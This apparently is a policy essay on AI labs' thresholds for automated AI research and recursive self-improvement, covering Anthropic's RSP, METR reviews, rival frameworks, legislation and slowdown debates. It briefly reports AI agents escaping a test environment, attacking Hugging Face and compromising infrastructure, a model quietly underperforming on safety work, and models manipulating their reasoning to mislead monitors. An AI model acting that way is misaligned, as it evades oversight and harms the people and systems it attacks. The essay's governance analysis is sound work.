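Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI R&D, partly because faster progress in AI would make the other dangers arrive sooner.

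Models can reach the threshold in two ways. They could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which is the more pressing question now. Anthropic would have to conclude that:

- AI capabilities are improving, or will improve, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI;
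- this is also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help;
- automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to hiring or extra computing power;
- progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as usual, as in Cotra's calculation. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. The February version of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April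 after readers pointed this out.

In July Anthropic changed the definition again. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI doubles it back to where it was. AI is then responsible for half of the progress, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress might just be continuing at a steady pace. This reasoning is sound, but a company can become deeply dependent on AI to do its research without meeting the definition. Anthropic also made the change only five weeks before it had to apply the new definition.

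### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. The company's plans for that point include ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as protecting models against theft by the best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic says it can't commit to these on its own.

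The firmest new duty is outside review of some of the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must give a report to at least one outside reviewer, with only legally necessary redactions, if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer then publishes an assessment, including a view on whether the public redactions were justified.

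Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Neither seems likely soon. OpenAI's best public model was roughly tied with Anthropic's in November, so Anthropic could hardly show a clear lead. And OpenAI's chief scientist says that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

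The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision about risks and any resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Both bodies must approve a Risk Report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share-offering filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

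At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Employees therefore have a way to object if the company's leaders play down a result, though they can't overturn the decision.

### One judgement, from August to November

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, rated the risk from automated R&D as "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in that rating than before because models had nearly mastered its best tests of research tasks. Anthropic therefore relied more on estimates of how fast its research was going. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the public conclusion that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which Anthropic stated with less certainty in the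 private version.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), alongside its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the "early warning threshold". These conclusions are compatible, because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it while the danger is still low.

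In the same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its S-1 filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra, who quotes the statement, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Within three months, published assessments of whether the threshold had been met included "not yet", "plausibly in July", "perhaps imminently" and "already".

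Much of the disagreement comes down to the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average since March 2024, whereas the policy also requires a doubling of the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year up to February 2025, but only 12.5 a year over the longer period to September 2025. If that faster first year is the right baseline, and Anthropic's own index would show the same difference, METR's estimate shrinks to

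1.9 × 12.5 / 15 ≈ 1.6

That would fall short of the threshold. But the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and the pace may have increased during the year. METR's "plausible" therefore describes the evidence better than a yes or no.

The condition about automation is easier to meet. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and the share is 44% under an alternative calculation that attributes more to computing power. Either share could reasonably count as "substantially attributable". Anyone disputing that the threshold was crossed therefore has better grounds for questioning the size of the acceleration than its cause.

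The S-1 statement adds less information than it seems to. Companies list many possible events in such filings, partly because shareholders can sue over known risks that a company left out. Anthropic had also written in the private report in August that it might already be above two. The company made that uncertainty public in the filing but didn't declare that it had crossed the threshold, so the filing didn't trigger the duties that follow.

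The process is also slow compared with the research. METR's verdict on whether the July models had crossed a threshold came in November, 113 days after the date the report covered. By then Anthropic was already working with better models. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year on the company's index, its models would have gained about nine points in that time.

### What outside inspectors may see and publish

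Anthropic invited METR to look at different parts of its work during the autumn, under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it. The table compares the terms with those in the RSP for models past the threshold.

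| Inspection | What the inspectors saw | What Anthropic could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, October | The internal Risk Report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| METR on automated R&D, November | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Redact anything non-public | METR had to describe some important redactions in general terms |
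| METR on acceleration, November | The same data, with interviews | Redact anything non-public | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |
| Review required past the threshold | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions | Hold reviewers to confidentiality | Anthropic has not declared the threshold crossed |

Anthropic gave up some control between October and November, because METR gained the right to disclose redactions. But the inspectors with the most access could share the smallest part of what they saw. This is partly unavoidable, because a reviewer who sees only a finished report has few trade secrets to reveal. The absence of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, since readers may learn less from an unredacted review of thin evidence than from a heavily redacted review by people who could question staff and check the records.

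The required review would not remove this problem. Its reviewers could criticise the company freely, but they would still have to keep details such as a model's architecture, cost or size confidential. The policy also requires reviewers who have no financial interest in Anthropic and don't depend entirely on such companies for their income or reputation. But it doesn't promise them permanent access, so METR's concern that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions would apply here too.

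### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover the same risk with different measures. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of DeepMind's.

| Company | Threshold for acceleration | Threshold for full automation | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation and likely to rise further | AI can replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Stronger security, full logging and outside review of heavily redacted reports |
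| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Stronger security at "High"; a halt to further development at "Critical" until the company has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |

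OpenAI's higher threshold has the most drastic consequence, but it is much harder to reach by acceleration alone. In the framework's example, the step from the model o1 to o3 would have to take about four weeks. A lab moving twice as fast as in 2024 would concern Anthropic but would still be far below this threshold.

The lower threshold is based on usefulness to researchers, so OpenAI could reach it even if its models improved no faster than before. It is debatable whether the automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September equals a mid-career engineer. An intern sounds more junior, but each researcher can run several at once. The announcement did not include an assessment under the framework's self-improvement category, which is surprising in a report about progress towards RSI.

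DeepMind's threshold for acceleration depends heavily on what counts as "substantially". If the October audit that reportedly found no measurable speed-up was right, the company is below the threshold however that word is defined. But an audit that can't detect a small acceleration could also be late in detecting a larger one. DeepMind does at least address internal use directly, which makes sense for models that can do the most harm when used in research before release.

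### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering internal automation. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

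However, the law defines a catastrophic risk by its possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident in which a model carries out a cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. Doubling the pace of research doesn't meet that definition by itself. A company could therefore comply without reporting what share of its research AI leads or how much faster its models are improving. The internal-use summaries go to the state, so the public may not see them. Anthropic uses a broader, plain-language meaning of catastrophic risk in its RSP and addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

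New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than California's usual 15 days. Incident deadlines help when something has clearly gone wrong, but gradual automation may never produce a distinct event to report.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies place on the European market. Companies can sign the code of practice of July 2025 to help show that they comply with the act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider when looking for serious risks, and it calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. But the act's preamble says its duties should not cover a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product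 or service to others. An unreleased model that only helps to build its successor might therefore be exempt, at least until the company sells something based on it.

SB 53 covers some dangers of internal use, and the European code covers the ability to automate research, but none of the three requires companies to regularly publish a figure for automation or acceleration. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose such figures voluntarily and sporadically, each with its own measures. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would write a common minimum standard. Companies could report directly to the government or include the figures in the safety reports that state and federal laws require. The measures of review and decision-making that Pistillo and colleagues suggest could be a starting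 point, but a standard would also need common definitions. Without them, one company could base its figure on merged code and another on all code.

OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. This requirement would be easier for OpenAI to meet than for a lab that publishes nothing, because OpenAI already collects the data. The requirement would still help readers, because a company that reports voluntarily can stop when the numbers become embarrassing.

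Some members of Congress want a ban instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. A ban on only those systems that build their successors without people would let every lab carry on as it does today, while a ban on any AI that helps to build better AI would prohibit using a model to fix a bug in training code. A workable ban would have to fall somewhere between the two, for example by prohibiting AI from starting large training runs without a person's approval.

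### Whether to slow down

Brinsa recounts that in September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding with those calls. Anthropic's explanation is that a slowdown by one company could make the world less safe. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

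According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will accept evaluators inside the company on its own, but wants any slowdown to cover the industry. He also reads its S-1 filing as making recursive self-improvement (RSI) the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. These positions can be consistent, since a company may sincerely want a rule that it couldn't follow alone without falling behind. But until its rivals agree to an industry-wide slowdown, Anthropic gives up little by supporting one. A company that expects to lose without RSI also has a strong reason to decide that the conditions for slowing down haven't been met.

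*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) summarises an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who warns that monitors can rely less and less on models' written reasoning, because advanced models can manipulate it and can complete some complex tasks without writing any. He concludes that companies must scale up their models only as fast as confidence in safety allows. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared standards. He also wants the companies' own frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

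Pachocki also says the strongest argument against slowing down is that the world needs much smarter models soon to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the answer to powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. The objection has force, but the argument isn't entirely circular, because a company could train a stronger model, use it to find and repair security holes, and still wait before letting it work on its successor. The need for defences is therefore a better reason to build such a model than to use it for RSI.

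OpenAI gives two more reasons to continue. An automated researcher could work on alignment as well as capabilities, and cheaper intelligence could benefit people everywhere. But the company doesn't conclude that rapid RSI is desirable, and says it can't assume that safety will keep up. People who oppose a slowdown outright have to assume that it will, or at least believe that waiting is more dangerous. The evidence that safety will keep up is mixed. Agents have done well at reducing failures that are easy to measure, but at least one model has quietly done worse on safety work.

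### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI slowed some of its AI development in the summer of 2026 after a swarm of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran training environments and later restored it with tighter controls. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

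The next restriction applied only to Astra. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that the model might have "critical" cyberattack abilities under the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

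These percentages are enough to work out how large a part Astra played. If Astra-class models had *A* chips before the restriction and other models had *B*, then

0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The total fell by only about 2%:

0.26 × 0.592 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02

Even if OpenAI had stopped all this work on Astra, the same rate of replacement would have cut the total by less than 4%.

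The case is limited evidence because it covers only one week and one kind of training. Most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August was for testing the new safety and security measures, so the 59.2% fall began from an unusual starting point, and some of it might have happened anyway as those tests ended. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures come from a company that wanted its restriction to work. A company that resented a limit might move the work even faster.

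A limit on one model can still keep a model with dangerous skills in a safer place, as OpenAI intended, but it is a poor way to slow research. Researchers can test a new training method on an older or smaller model and apply it to the restricted one later, so some of the diverted work may speed up development of the restricted model's successor. A rule that named particular models would also give companies a reason to develop the same abilities in a model it didn't name.

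The July shutdown of a service that many experiments shared reduced the total, at least for a while. Limits on shared infrastructure or on all the computing power used for AI R&D would therefore be more likely to slow a lab than limits on single models. But the broader limits would be harder to enforce from outside, because inspectors would need to know how a company divides its chips between research, safety work and customers.
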